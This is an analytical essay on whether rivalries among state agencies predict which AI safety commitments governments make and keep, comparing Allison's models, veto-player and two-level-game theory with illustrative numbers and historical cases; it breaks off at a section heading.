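# Predicting national AI safety commitments from rivalries among state agencies

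## What is being predicted, and from what?

Over the past few years, governments have made many public promises about the risks of AI. They have passed laws, given orders to their own departments, arranged to test companies' models, signed declarations with other states and opened talks with rivals. They have kept some of these promises and let others lapse. One way to guess which will last is to look at the ministries, armed services and regulators whose officials have to agree to a promise and carry it out, but often want different things.

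In June 2026, for example, the United States made a safety commitment while its agencies were still fighting over who would lead it. An executive order from President Trump invited the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so that officials could run classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, sought to lead the review. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service inside the Defense Department, had more influence in Washington and looked certain to insist on a major role. Most of the government's expertise in testing such models was in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation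 (CAISI), which has no power to stop a release. The White House had forced out CAISI's new head in April, four days into the job, over past work for the AI company Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations.

Would knowing about that fight have improved a forecast of what became of the promise? More generally, do agency divisions predict which AI safety commitments a state makes and keeps? An agency here is any ministry, regulator, military or intelligence body, or office of a head of government with its own mandate. The European Commission's departments also count. An agency division is a disagreement between agencies over what the policy should be or who should run it.

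There are two simpler alternatives to predicting commitments from agency rivalries. The unitary-actor model treats the state as one decision-maker choosing the best response to other states. In the leader-dominance model, the head of government's preference decides the outcome, whatever the agencies want. Both models need far less information than a study of the agencies does, so if either predicts commitments equally well, there is little reason to study the agencies.

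### What counts as a commitment

An AI safety commitment is a public undertaking by a state, binding or not, to reduce the risks of AI. This definition excludes promises that companies make to a state, although people often count them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines promises of this kind, which the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. The state's commitment covers only what the state undertook to do, such as testing the models that companies hand over.

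Promises to spread the use of AI also fall outside the definition. In *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) scored 20 of the 148 commitments that G7 leaders made in June 2025. Two of the 20 directly concerned AI, one on helping small firms adopt it and the other on using it in energy systems. Members' compliance averaged 88 percent on each, but these scores are not evidence about safety. Shamir and Khullar (2025) noted in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the summit.

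What remains comes in five main types.

| Type | Example | What the state must do afterwards | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The EU's AI Act | Staff the regulators and enforce the rules | The legislature amends or repeals it |
| Executive order | The US order of June 2026 | Build the tests and run them | A president revokes it |
| Voluntary testing arrangement | CAISI's arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI | Keep enough skilled testers | Either side walks away |
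| Joint declaration | The US–Chinese affirmation in Lima in 2024 of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Hold its own practice to the text | Officials stop acting on it |
| Bilateral channel | The US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 | Send a delegation again | Nobody schedules the next meeting |

The types of commitment overlap. For instance, the order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary testing arrangement. The types also differ in how many people can block them. A law needs the consent of several veto players, actors who can each block a change to existing policy, whereas a president can sign an order over a department's objections. The same quarrel between agencies might therefore stop a law but not affect an order.

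### Making and keeping

A government makes a commitment by adopting it and keeps it by funding, staffing and carrying it out. Adoption can usually be dated by a vote, a signature or a published text, but some cases are unclear. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, and the US government at first issued no matching statement. Perhaps China had made that commitment and the United States had not yet made it.

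Keeping a commitment is harder to observe than making one. Signs that a government is keeping one include a budget line, a named and staffed office, staff with time for the work, published results, and enforcement against violators. Repeal is the clearest sign that it is not. These signs can conflict, as the US government's rules for its own agencies show. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked each of 45 requirements in two executive orders and a statute. In late 2022, they could verify from public material that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of them.

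*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) checked compliance with the rules that followed President Biden's 2023 executive order. Thirty of 35 large agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement about their use of AI, whereas only five of 40 had published the equivalent plan under a 2019 order. By that measure, agencies were keeping the commitment much better than before. But 65 percent of agencies had asked Congress for no money specifically for AI, and 89 percent of the publicly named chief AI officers already held another main job. Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, nine explained how their safeguards for generative AI worked. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) also cites a count in which nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities contained explicit guardrails. A forecaster who had agreed beforehand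 to count plans would have scored the commitment as kept, even though counting money and people would mostly have shown neglect. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Whether a commitment appears to have been met also depends on who checks. The White House maintained that it had missed no deadline under Biden's order, and Congress's auditors found that agencies had fully implemented all thirteen requirements the auditors selected. Outside researchers, who had only public records, had more trouble confirming compliance. A lack of public evidence is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise, and presumably weakest where the work is classified.

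Some promises are so undemanding that hardly any state could break them. At New Delhi in 2023, the G20 leaders undertook to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) rates all twenty members, including Russia and China, as fully compliant. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that compliance with treaties is often high because of what states choose to put in them. It defines depth as the extent to which an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. Any count of kept promises needs to allow for depth, because otherwise a forecaster could build a good record most easily by predicting that states will continue to hold discussions.

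### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison greatly influenced the practice of explaining a state's actions by contests within it. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) used three models to explain the same decision, the US naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, which followed the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. Allison's book *Essence of Decision* (1971) developed the argument and gave the models the names now in common use.

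Model I, the rational actor model, treats the government as one person with goals, options and an estimate of what each option will bring. Analysts who use it explain an act by showing what purpose it served. On this account, the blockade was the sensible middle course because it was firm enough to show resolve but mild enough to leave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, room to retreat. The model also predicts that a state becomes less likely to choose an option as the option's disadvantages grow.

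Model II, the organizational process model, starts from the fact that large organizations work by routine, so leaders can choose only among things that some organization already knows how to do. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted a small, precise air strike on the missiles. The Air Force, working from an existing plan for a war with Cuba, proposed a huge bombardment instead, partly because US manuals classed the missiles as mobile. No one established until the second week that moving one took six days, and by then the precise strike had dropped out of the discussion. The model's forecasting rule is to expect an organization to do tomorrow roughly what it does today.

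Model III, the governmental politics model, treats the decision as the result of bargaining among officials who hold different jobs, see different sides of the problem and have unequal power. The outcome may not be exactly what any of them wanted. Kennedy first leaned toward an air strike, but the advisers he trusted most, who were the defense secretary, his brother and his closest aide, then backed a blockade. If other people had made the same arguments, the decision might have been different.

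Allison compared his three models to different explanations of a chess game in which observers can see the pieces move but not who moves them. Most observers assume a single player with a plan. The moves could also come from several semi-independent groups that each move their own pieces by fixed routine, or from several players with different aims who bargain over every move.

Model III is the closest ancestor of what is now usually called the bureaucratic-politics model, which treats policy as the result of bargaining among agencies with different interests and power. Model II is more relevant to whether a state keeps its commitments than to whether it makes them, because it concerns what an agency can do once it has a task. Allison did not number the leader-dominance model, but mentioned it as a variant of Model I in which the leader's preferences replace the nation's. It deserves separate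 treatment because a leader may overrule every agency and still do something one would not predict from the national interest.

The models have a serious weakness as forecasting tools. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, sorted models of policymaking by the number of decision-makers, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. Models II and III, which Allison presumably meant to keep apart, could fall into the same category. Bendor and Hammond also found that many of the hypotheses follow only loosely from the assumptions. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that some of the conceptual problems remained in the book's revised 1999 edition. An account in which many people push for different outcomes can fit nearly any result after the event, so later theorists wrote formal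 versions with stricter assumptions.

### What each agency might want

Allison's article popularized the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", which he credited to Don K. Price. Applied to AI, the saying suggests what interest each of four kinds of agency would have, though any of these hypotheses may be wrong in a given case.

- Foreign ministries want agreements, because negotiating them is their work. They should favor declarations and channels, including thin ones.
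- Militaries want freedom of action. They should resist limits on weapons and ask for exemptions from general rules.
- Economic planners, such as China's National Development and Reform Commission, want growth. They should resist anything that slows the building or use of AI.
- Regulators want jurisdiction. They should favor binding rules, provided that they are the ones who apply them.

Real agencies don't always fit these descriptions. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic to assess whether the company's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, although the agency's responsibility for US nuclear weapons might suggest that it would think like a military body. The US has no planning ministry, and the Treasury has a large part in the new dialogue with China because its secretary led the trade negotiations that produced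 it. Foreign ministries also have internal disagreements. For the 2024 Geneva talks, China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania but not its arms control department.

People also bring their own histories to a job. Allison thought the saying worked best for budgets and weapons purchases, where an official's position largely determines their view, and warned that personal commitments make it less reliable elsewhere. The removal of CAISI's head over a former employer is hard to predict from any agency's interests.

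Governments may also break promises because nobody is able to keep them. Asia Society's analysts describe an expertise-authority gap in both Washington and Beijing, where the bodies that can evaluate AI models are not the ones with power. Lawrence and colleagues likewise blamed the poor record they found on thin staffing and vague mandates. These problems can exist without rivalry, so a forecaster who attributes an agency's missed deadlines to rivalry may be mistaking a staff shortage for a conflict.

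### Substance and turf

Agencies can disagree about what the government should do (substance) or about which of them should do it (turf). A rough test is whether an agency would drop its objection if it got the job.

During the Cuban missile crisis, agencies disagreed both about what to do and about which of them would do it. On October 4, 1962, a committee of intelligence officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba. The flight that found the missiles took place on October 14. For part of that time, the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as a drone. The CIA and the Air Force agreed that a plane should go but argued about whose pilot would fly it.

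Disputes over substance and disputes over turf may well have different effects. A dispute over substance gives someone a reason to block a commitment or weaken its text, so it should affect whether the commitment is made and how strong it is. In a dispute over turf, every agency involved wants the program to exist, so the text may be unaffected, but the dispute can later cause delay, duplicated work or an office without a clear owner. Turf rivalry might even make commitments more likely, if each agency hurries to produce its own plan. There is little reason to be confident about any of this before looking at cases.

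In practice, the agency that wins control also decides part of the substance of the commitments. For example, if cyber agencies win control of reviewing frontier models, they will probably test mostly for cyberattacks, and other dangers such as help with biological weapons may get less attention.

### What it would take to predict anything

Divisions among agencies can help predict a decision only if they are visible beforehand. After a promise fails, reporters and scholars look for a feud behind it, and they usually find one because agencies disagree about nearly everything. A feud found that way can at best explain the failure. Allison suggested what evidence might be available earlier. In the mid-1950s, American analysts reasoned from Soviet interests and predicted a large, rapid buildup of long-range bombers, which never came. The Soviet Air Force was weak within its own military, and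 a buildup on that scale would have required noisy budget fights among the services, which analysts could have watched for. For AI, the equivalents might be budget requests, rival drafts, public testimony and delegation lists, all of which are easier to obtain in Washington or Brussels than in Beijing.

The divisions must also add something to what a forecaster already knows from the state's interests and the leader's stated views. In symbols, with I for interests, L for the leader's views and D for agency divisions, the claim is that

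P(kept | I, L, D) ≠ P(kept | I, L).

Suppose a leader supports ten promises and the national interest favors all of them. A forecaster who ignores the agencies gives each promise a 70 percent chance of surviving. A second forecaster considers the agencies that must carry the promises out, and gives 90 percent to the six that have a willing agency in charge and 40 percent to the four whose ownership is contested. Both forecasters expect seven promises to survive, but the second also predicts which ones are more likely to, and the results can test that prediction.

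Even if disputes among agencies predict which commitments fail, they may add nothing to a unitary-actor model. Agencies fight hardest over demanding commitments, which are more likely to fail anyway. The disputes may therefore only reflect how demanding a commitment is, which a unitary-actor model could include without any information about the agencies. A fair test would compare similarly demanding commitments, some contested inside the government and some not.

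In 1969, many analysts expected the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop deploying defenses against ballistic missiles. Allison thought this much less likely, because it would mean virtually dismantling the Soviet organization that ran them. He also predicted that agreements would be easier to reach if they left the major players' power intact. In 1972, the two governments signed a treaty that limited such defenses and let the Soviet Union keep the system around Moscow. Allison's first forecast looks too pessimistic and his second fairly good, but his overall accuracy can't be measured because he attached no probability to either.

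## What does each model say a state will do?

Allison's forecasts about missile defense could have turned out to be wrong. Comparing the three models on AI safety commitments requires that their predictions could be wrong too, so each model must rule out some things a state might do. Invented numbers are enough to show what each one rules out.

### One actor facing a rival

Suppose two rival states choose each year whether to hold back with AI, for instance by testing frontier models before their armed forces use them, or to race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1, although both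 would prefer 3. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

Restraint becomes possible when the game repeats, because a state that cheats today can suffer for it later. Let δ be the weight that a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. The weight is low if the government is impatient or expects the contest to end soon. Suppose that each state holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A state that always holds back gets 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

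δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Mutual restraint can therefore last if both states value next year at least half as much as this year. The threshold depends on how the rival retaliates. Under tit for tat, in which each state copies the other's last move, a state can cheat once and return to cooperation after one bad year. It gains 2 this year and loses 3 the next, so restraint can last only if both states value next year at least two-thirds as much as this year.

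Even above the threshold, states may not show restraint, because two states that expect each other to race will keep racing however patient they are. The model predicts more firmly that, below the threshold, a promise of restraint will fail if it requires a state to give something up.

On this account, policy changes when something outside the government, such as a rival's capability, changes the payoffs. A state with a large lead has less to fear from a race. If mutual racing gives it 2 instead of 1, its threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. A state with a weight of 0.6 would refuse restraint while it was far ahead and could accept it after its rival had caught up. New dangers can also change the payoffs. If an accident convinces both governments that even the winner of a race would suffer, the payoff for racing alone might fall from 5 to 4, and the threshold would fall from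 0.5 to 0.33.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. If a state needs two years to discover that its rival is cheating, the rival collects the payoff of 5 twice, and the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. With three years it is about 0.79. Bendor and Hammond describe a game in which the United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba and the Soviet Union decides whether to put missiles there. Close inspection deters the missiles but wastes money if there are none, while lax inspection encourages the Soviet Union to install them. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. With Bendor and Hammond's payoffs, the Soviet Union would install missiles 60 percent of the time. If inspecting an honest rival were cheaper, so that the American payoff in that case rose from −1 to 1, the figure would drop to 33 percent. Better tools for checking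 what a rival does with AI should therefore reduce violations as well as make agreements easier to reach.

Many AI safety commitments, such as an order to test models domestically, involve no bargain with a rival. Under the unitary-actor model, a state will adopt these if their benefits to the country outweigh their drawbacks. With or without a bargain, a reorganization or a new minister should make no difference. If a commitment collapsed after a reshuffle while the rival, the means of verification and the known dangers stayed the same, that would be evidence against the model. But a forecaster has to estimate the payoffs and how much weight the state gives the future in advance. Otherwise, the forecaster could explain any broken promise afterwards by assuming the state was impatient.

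### Four agencies and one rule

The bureaucratic-politics model needs more information. For example, a proposed rule on testing AI systems before the government uses them might range in strictness from 0 (no rule) to 10, with current policy at 3. Each agency has a preferred point and likes other points less the farther they are from it.

| Agency | Preferred strictness | Influence | What it would accept in place of 3 |
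|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 2 | 0.45 | 1 to 3 |
| Economic planner | 4 | 0.56 | 3 to 5 |
| Foreign ministry | 7 | 0.36 | 3 to 10 |
| Regulator | 8 | 0.50 | 3 to 10 |

An agency's influence could be its power multiplied by how much it cares about the issue. A military with a power of 0.9 that cares half as much about the issue as about its main concerns would have an influence of 0.45.

If no agency can block the others, a simple guess is that policy ends up at the average of their positions, weighted by influence:

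(2 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.56 + 7 × 0.36 + 8 × 0.50) / 1.87 ≈ 5.2.

No agency asked for 5.2, which fits Allison's idea that bargaining can produce a policy nobody wanted. But the average represents bargaining only crudely. *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* (Hoyt 2000) lists splitting the difference as only one way officials compromise. They can also trade, with one side giving way now in return for a concession later or on another issue. This does not establish how well weighted averages forecast real decisions.

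A rule at 5.2 would leave both the military and the planner worse off than current policy does, so either would refuse it if it could. The rule would be 3.2 points from the military's preferred strictness and 1.2 points from the planner's, while current policy is 1 point from each.

The outcome changes if all four agencies are veto players, meaning that each must agree to any change in policy. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) measures the scope for change by the win-set of the current policy, which is the set of alternatives that could replace it. An alternative belongs to the win-set only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. The military will accept only a looser rule and the planner only a stricter one, so the win-set is empty and policy stays at 3, even if the foreign ministry and the regulator have most of the influence in the government.

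Now suppose the drafters exempt the military. It no longer cares how strict the rule is and drops its objection. The other three agencies can agree on anything between 3 and 5. At 5, the planner is indifferent between the new rule and the old one. Where the rule falls in that range depends on who drafts it. The planner would propose 4. The regulator would propose something just under 5, and the planner would accept it if the only alternative were no change. An exemption can therefore make a commitment possible and also make it stricter for everyone else.

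If the three agencies settle on 5 and make the planner the implementing agency, the planner can grant waivers, understaff the inspections and read the text generously until the rule in practice is at 4. The foreign ministry and the regulator both want to undo this, but they can't, because changing the rule requires the planner's consent and the planner now has exactly what it wants. Tsebelis argues more generally in *Veto Players* that policy stability leads to high bureaucratic independence, because when those in charge find it hard to agree on a new policy, they also find it hard to correct an agency that has departed from the old one.

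If the regulator ran the program, it could instead tighten the rule in practice to 8. Anywhere between 4 and 8, the three agencies can't agree on a change, because loosening the rule hurts the regulator and tightening it hurts the planner. The same text might end up at 4 or 8, depending on which agency ran the program. A planner that foresaw this would refuse the deal at 5 unless it ran the program itself or the text left little room for interpretation. This may be one reason agencies fight so hard over who will lead. Courts, budgets and legislators limit how far any agency can drift, but a forecaster can check the predicted direction of drift.

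Tsebelis proves in general form that adding a veto player never enlarges the win-set, and neither does moving two veto players farther apart along the same line. An agency can also change its position without affecting what the agencies can agree on. If the regulator moves from 8 to 10, the three civilian agencies can still agree only on something between 3 and 5, but if the planner moves from 4 to 4.5, they can go as high as 6. Forecasters should therefore pay most attention to the agency closest to blocking the change, which may not be the most vocal one.

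New dangers also change this model's prediction, but they do so by changing the status quo. Tsebelis points out that if no agreement is reached, the result need not be the old policy. As AI systems become more capable, an unchanged testing rule may protect people less, as if it had dropped from 3 to 1. All four agencies, including the military, would then accept any rule between 1 and 3. The model predicts that they will restore roughly the old level of protection, whereas a unitary state might adopt a much stricter rule.

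A win-set shows only which changes are possible. Agencies may leave a small win-set unused because negotiating takes time and effort. Tsebelis was writing about presidents, legislative chambers and governing parties, which have vetoes under a constitution or a coalition agreement. Few ministries have a veto that secure. A forecaster who treats an agency as a veto player therefore needs evidence from the particular case, such as a rule that requires the agency's signature or a record of the agency stopping similar proposals.

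### Bargaining at home and abroad

When a commitment needs another state's agreement, agencies in both states matter. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described such talks as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and each must get the result accepted at home at the other. Putnam counted any process needed to endorse or carry out an agreement as ratification, even without a vote. Ministries and armed services can therefore ratify an agreement or refuse to. For example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930.

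Putnam defines a state's win-set as the set of agreements that would gain acceptance at home, and a deal requires the two states' win-sets to overlap. Suppose the state whose civilian agencies will accept a rule between 3 and 5 is negotiating with a rival whose agencies want a joint rule between 4 and 8. The two can agree on anything from 4 to 5. If the planner will accept nothing above 4.2, a deal is still possible, but only between 4 and 4.2, near the bottom of the rival's range. If the planner's limit falls to 3.8, the talks fail. Opposition at home therefore gives a negotiator more leverage until it makes agreement impossible.

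Putnam showed that a divided government can make more agreements than a more united one. Suppose 45 percent of the officials with a say prefer agreement A to no agreement, and no agreement to B. Another 45 percent prefer B to no agreement, and no agreement to A. The remaining 10 percent like B best but would take either agreement over none. In a straight vote against no agreement, A and B would each win by 55 to 45, so the government could sign either one. If 90 percent of the officials had instead shared the first group's view, only A could have passed.

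The main example in Putnam's article is the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a faction already wanted what the other governments were demanding but was too weak to win alone. In West Germany, for instance, officials in the Chancellor's Office and Economics Ministry favored a stimulus, but the Finance Ministry opposed it. The international bargain gave these factions the support they needed. For AI, this suggests asking whether an agency that is losing the argument within one government wants the same thing as the other government.

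Divisions do more harm when officials all want the same concessions from the other side and disagree only about how hard to push. They also do harm when each agency sets the position on its own issue. In the negotiations on the law of the sea, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. Putnam warned that other countries would almost certainly reject a package built from every agency's favorite demand.

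The two-level game model also includes two ways a state can break a promise. In voluntary defection, the state could keep the promise but gains more by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In involuntary defection, the negotiator meant to keep the promise but couldn't get the necessary people at home to go along. For example, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, made President Nixon a promise about textiles and couldn't deliver it. If a state drops an AI commitment soon after a rival is caught cheating, the defection looks voluntary. If nothing has changed abroad and the agency that had to do the work never agreed to it, the defection was probably involuntary. The two can be hard to tell apart, partly because a government that chose to cheat has a reason to blame its bureaucracy.

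### The leader decides

Krasner (1972) objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that Allison had treated agencies as more independent than they are. The president appoints and can dismiss the heads of the big departments, who tend to share the president's views. The president also decides who takes part in a decision, which office gets a task and, to a large extent, whose budget grows. During the missile crisis, Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert, whose job gave him no claim to a role in the decision. Kennedy also overruled his advisers when they decided to bomb an antiaircraft site after the loss of a U-2 over Cuba.

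Krasner argued that agencies make policy by themselves only when the president isn't paying attention, and that what the president pays attention to depends on the president's values. Krasner also thought that organizational routines could not explain sudden changes such as Nixon's visit to China.

In the leader-dominance model, the leader alone decides policy. As Tsebelis notes, when one person decides, policy sits at that person's preferred point and moves if they change their mind or leave office. With a leader at 6, the testing rule from the earlier example would be at 6, however influential the four agencies were. If a successor preferred 1, the rule would move to 1 even if every agency kept its old view. A change of leader is therefore a good time to test the model, provided that the agencies' positions and the threats from abroad stay roughly the same.

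An observer who infers what the leader wanted from what the government did will find that leaders always get their way. Krasner's exception for neglected issues also allows any failed prediction to be explained by saying that the leader must have been busy. Both the leader's preference and the leader's attention therefore have to be established with evidence from before the decision, such as speeches, the appointment of a trusted aide to run the policy, or time in the leader's schedule. Much of AI safety policy concerns technical matters such as evaluation standards, which heads of government presumably think about rarely. Krasner could therefore be right about crises even if agencies have a great deal of discretion over AI safety policy.

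Krasner also conceded that Allison was more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them. Kennedy gave the blockade almost all of his time. He ordered the Navy to move it in from 800 miles to 500, to give Khrushchev longer to think, but the Navy apparently did not do so promptly. If a president had that much trouble with an operation he was watching closely, the model should do better at predicting which AI commitments a state makes than which ones it keeps.

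A leader who wants a commitment may still have to bargain for support. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) argues that dovish presidents lack credibility when they call for arms reductions, and can make up for it by giving informed legislators something in return for their endorsement. This is compatible with a weak version of leader dominance, in which the leader chooses the goal, but contradicts the claim that other people's views don't matter.

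Hoyt tried to settle the dispute by setting three conditions for applying the bureaucratic politics model: a group makes the decision, no member is powerful enough to settle it alone, and the members disagree. The missile crisis fits these conditions poorly because Kennedy made the final choice and missed many of the group's meetings. Like evidence of agency divisions, Hoyt's conditions are useful for forecasting only if someone applies them before the decision is made.

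### Problems with Allison's logic

Bendor and Hammond's more basic complaint was that Allison had not compared the models fairly. His rational actor apparently had a single goal and chose once, with no uncertainty about the rival's motives and no formal treatment of how the rival would respond. The repeated game and the inspection game show that such an actor can explain much more with modest additions. Allison's study therefore can't establish that unitary-state explanations are worse than the alternatives, and shows at most that a very simple version is inadequate.

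They also attacked the idea that organizations with simple rules must behave simply. Suppose that an agency calculates each year's decision from the previous year's by the rule

x(next) = 3.7 × x × (1 − x).

Starting from 0.4, this gives about 0.89, 0.37, 0.86 and 0.44, and it never settles down. Bendor and Hammond's point was that to predict what an agency will do, one has to know which routine it follows and what sets it off, not just that it follows one. They did not claim that any real agency works this way.

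Organizations can also perform better than their parts. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work independently on the same key component. If n teams each succeed with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three AI testing offices that each had a 50 percent chance of spotting a dangerous capability would together have an 87.5 percent chance. Turf rivalry typically produces duplicate programs, so some rivalry might help a state keep a commitment to test. The benefit would be smaller if the offices used the same tests or refused to share what they found.

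Bendor and Hammond asked why, in the governmental politics model, a president would bargain with people the president can order to act and then fire. One plausible reason they found is that subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, who can cause trouble for the president. Another is that subordinates may know things the president doesn't, although they would then be more likely to manipulate the president quietly than to bargain. An agency may lack either advantage, so a forecaster has to check whether it has one. The model also included almost nothing about hierarchy, even though the way a government is organized determines which disputes reach the top and which junior officials settle.

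Officials in different agencies may want the same thing but hold different beliefs about how to get it, so they have reason to try to persuade each other before they start trading concessions. If two agencies disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous, good test results should bring them closer together, but the results should make little difference if one agency wants fewer restrictions however dangerous the model is.

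Finally, Bendor and Hammond thought the model contained so many variables that it could barely explain one case. They would have concentrated on a few, perhaps an agency's formal authority, its expertise and its support outside the executive. The four-agency example is similarly simple. It leaves out personalities, friendships and much else that might matter, but this lets it make predictions that could be proved wrong.

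One reply to this is that the unitary-actor model assumes the state's payoffs, which most need explaining. Someone has to decide that mutual restraint is worth 3 to the state and racing alone is worth 5, and a defense ministry and a regulator would probably give different numbers. Putnam observed that central decision-makers disagree about the national interest on nearly all important issues, and suggested treating "the state" as a plural noun. In the example with no vetoes, an outside observer might see a rule at 5.2 and conclude that this is what the state prefers. If the military's influence then doubled, the average that sets the rule would fall to about 4.6. The state's preference would seem to have changed, although no agency's preference had changed and nothing had happened abroad.

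A group may not have a consistent preference. Tsebelis gives the example of three legislators who decide two issues by majority vote. Unless their preferred policies lie on a straight line when plotted on the two issues, some majority will always prefer another policy to the one in force. Agencies seldom vote, but shifting coalitions among them could have a similar effect.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that forecasters need to study agencies. If the balance of influence among agencies is stable, the resulting preference will be too, and forecasters can treat it as the state's own without much loss. Bendor and Hammond accept that it is sometimes useful to treat many people as one unit. Information about agencies should help most when influence is shifting inside the government, or when the agency that carries out a promise wants something different from those who made it.

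### The predictions side by side

The models sometimes predict the same thing. All three can account for an exemption for the armed forces, for example, so such an exemption is weak evidence for any of them.

| | Unitary actor | Bureaucratic politics | Leader dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | The state commits when rivals catch up, verification improves or a new danger appears | The state commits when every agency with a veto prefers the commitment to the status quo, or when the others buy off the one that doesn't | The state commits when the leader wants it and gives it attention |
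| Wording | As strict as the state's interests and the means of verification allow | As strict as the most reluctant veto player will accept, or a compromise near the weighted average if nobody has a veto | Close to what the leader said beforehand |
| Exemptions | Cover activities in which restraint would help a rival or in which nobody could verify it | Cover agencies that could block the text, including activities of theirs that don't matter to any rival | Cover what the leader wants to keep free, and powerful agencies get none if the leader objects |
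| Keeping | Lasts while the payoffs favor it, whichever agency is in charge | Drifts toward what the implementing agency wants, or lapses if that agency never wanted it | Lasts while the leader stays in office and interested |
| Evidence against the model | Commitments change after a reorganization while conditions abroad stay the same | Contested and uncontested commitments of similar difficulty do equally well | Commitments survive a successor who opposed them, or fail under a leader who gave them close attention |

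## How well did agency divisions predict policy before AI?

Political scientists have tested the bureaucratic-politics model for about half a century, mostly on wars, weapons and treaties. Forecasting policy from agency divisions rests on four assumptions: an official's agency predicts the official's position, the agency has some influence over the decision, positions and influence together predict the outcome, and the implementing agency affects compliance. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because an agency might predictably oppose a treaty and lose, or lose and then quietly ignore the treaty.

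An early test covered many countries but measured agency divisions badly. Brady and Kegley (1977), in *Bureaucratic Determinants of Foreign Policy*, ranked 35 countries on seven features of their governments, such as their size and how often the head of state took part in decisions. They compared these rankings with how hostile each country was abroad, how many international organizations it had joined and how many other states it dealt with regularly. Bargaining among agencies was associated with membership in more organizations, but not with hostility or the number of partners. Overall, the features of a government had only a modest effect. Public reports seldom describe disputes inside governments, so Brady and Kegley treated any involvement by an agency as a sign of conflict and couldn't tell whether ministries agreed or fought. Later researchers looked at fewer decisions in more detail.

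### Advice in a crisis

If officials' views follow their agencies' interests, diplomats should give less warlike advice than defense officials. US presidents from Eisenhower to Carter considered using force on at least 61 occasions, and enough records survive to compare what their advisers recommended. In nearly half of these cases, civilian officials from the State and Defense departments gave similar advice. Defense officials were more aggressive in 30 percent of the cases and State officials in 25 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individuals also changed sides. In 1969, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved of bombing Cambodia and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it. Three years later, Rogers consented to B-52 strikes on industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Laird opposed them.

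An adviser's agency was a better guide to what the adviser would talk about. The records contain 5,404 statements by 176 speakers. A text classifier trained on 475 hand-labeled passages sorted the statements by whether they concerned an adversary's forces or its politics, including its resolve and the strength of its government. The classifier matched the human labels 88 percent of the time. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, the State Department's advice scored 0.89 on a scale from 0 (military) to 1 (political). Advice from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, averaged 0.35.

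State officials also sounded less certain. Words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable" made up 5.6 percent of what they said, compared with 5.0 percent for other advisers. That is 12 percent more, with a margin of error of 11 points, so the real gap could be tiny. The gap was 38 percent, with a margin of 27 points, between diplomats talking about politics and defense advisers talking about military matters. One explanation is that a foreign government's resolve is harder to observe than its tanks, and diplomats who specialize in judging resolve know how little of it they can observe.

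These results weaken the link between an adviser's agency and policy position, at least for senior advisers in a crisis. Krasner would attribute this to presidents' power to choose and dismiss these advisers. But the comparison of recommendations leaves out uniformed officers and covers the use of force, not budgets or jurisdiction.

### The navy that its admirals should have shaped

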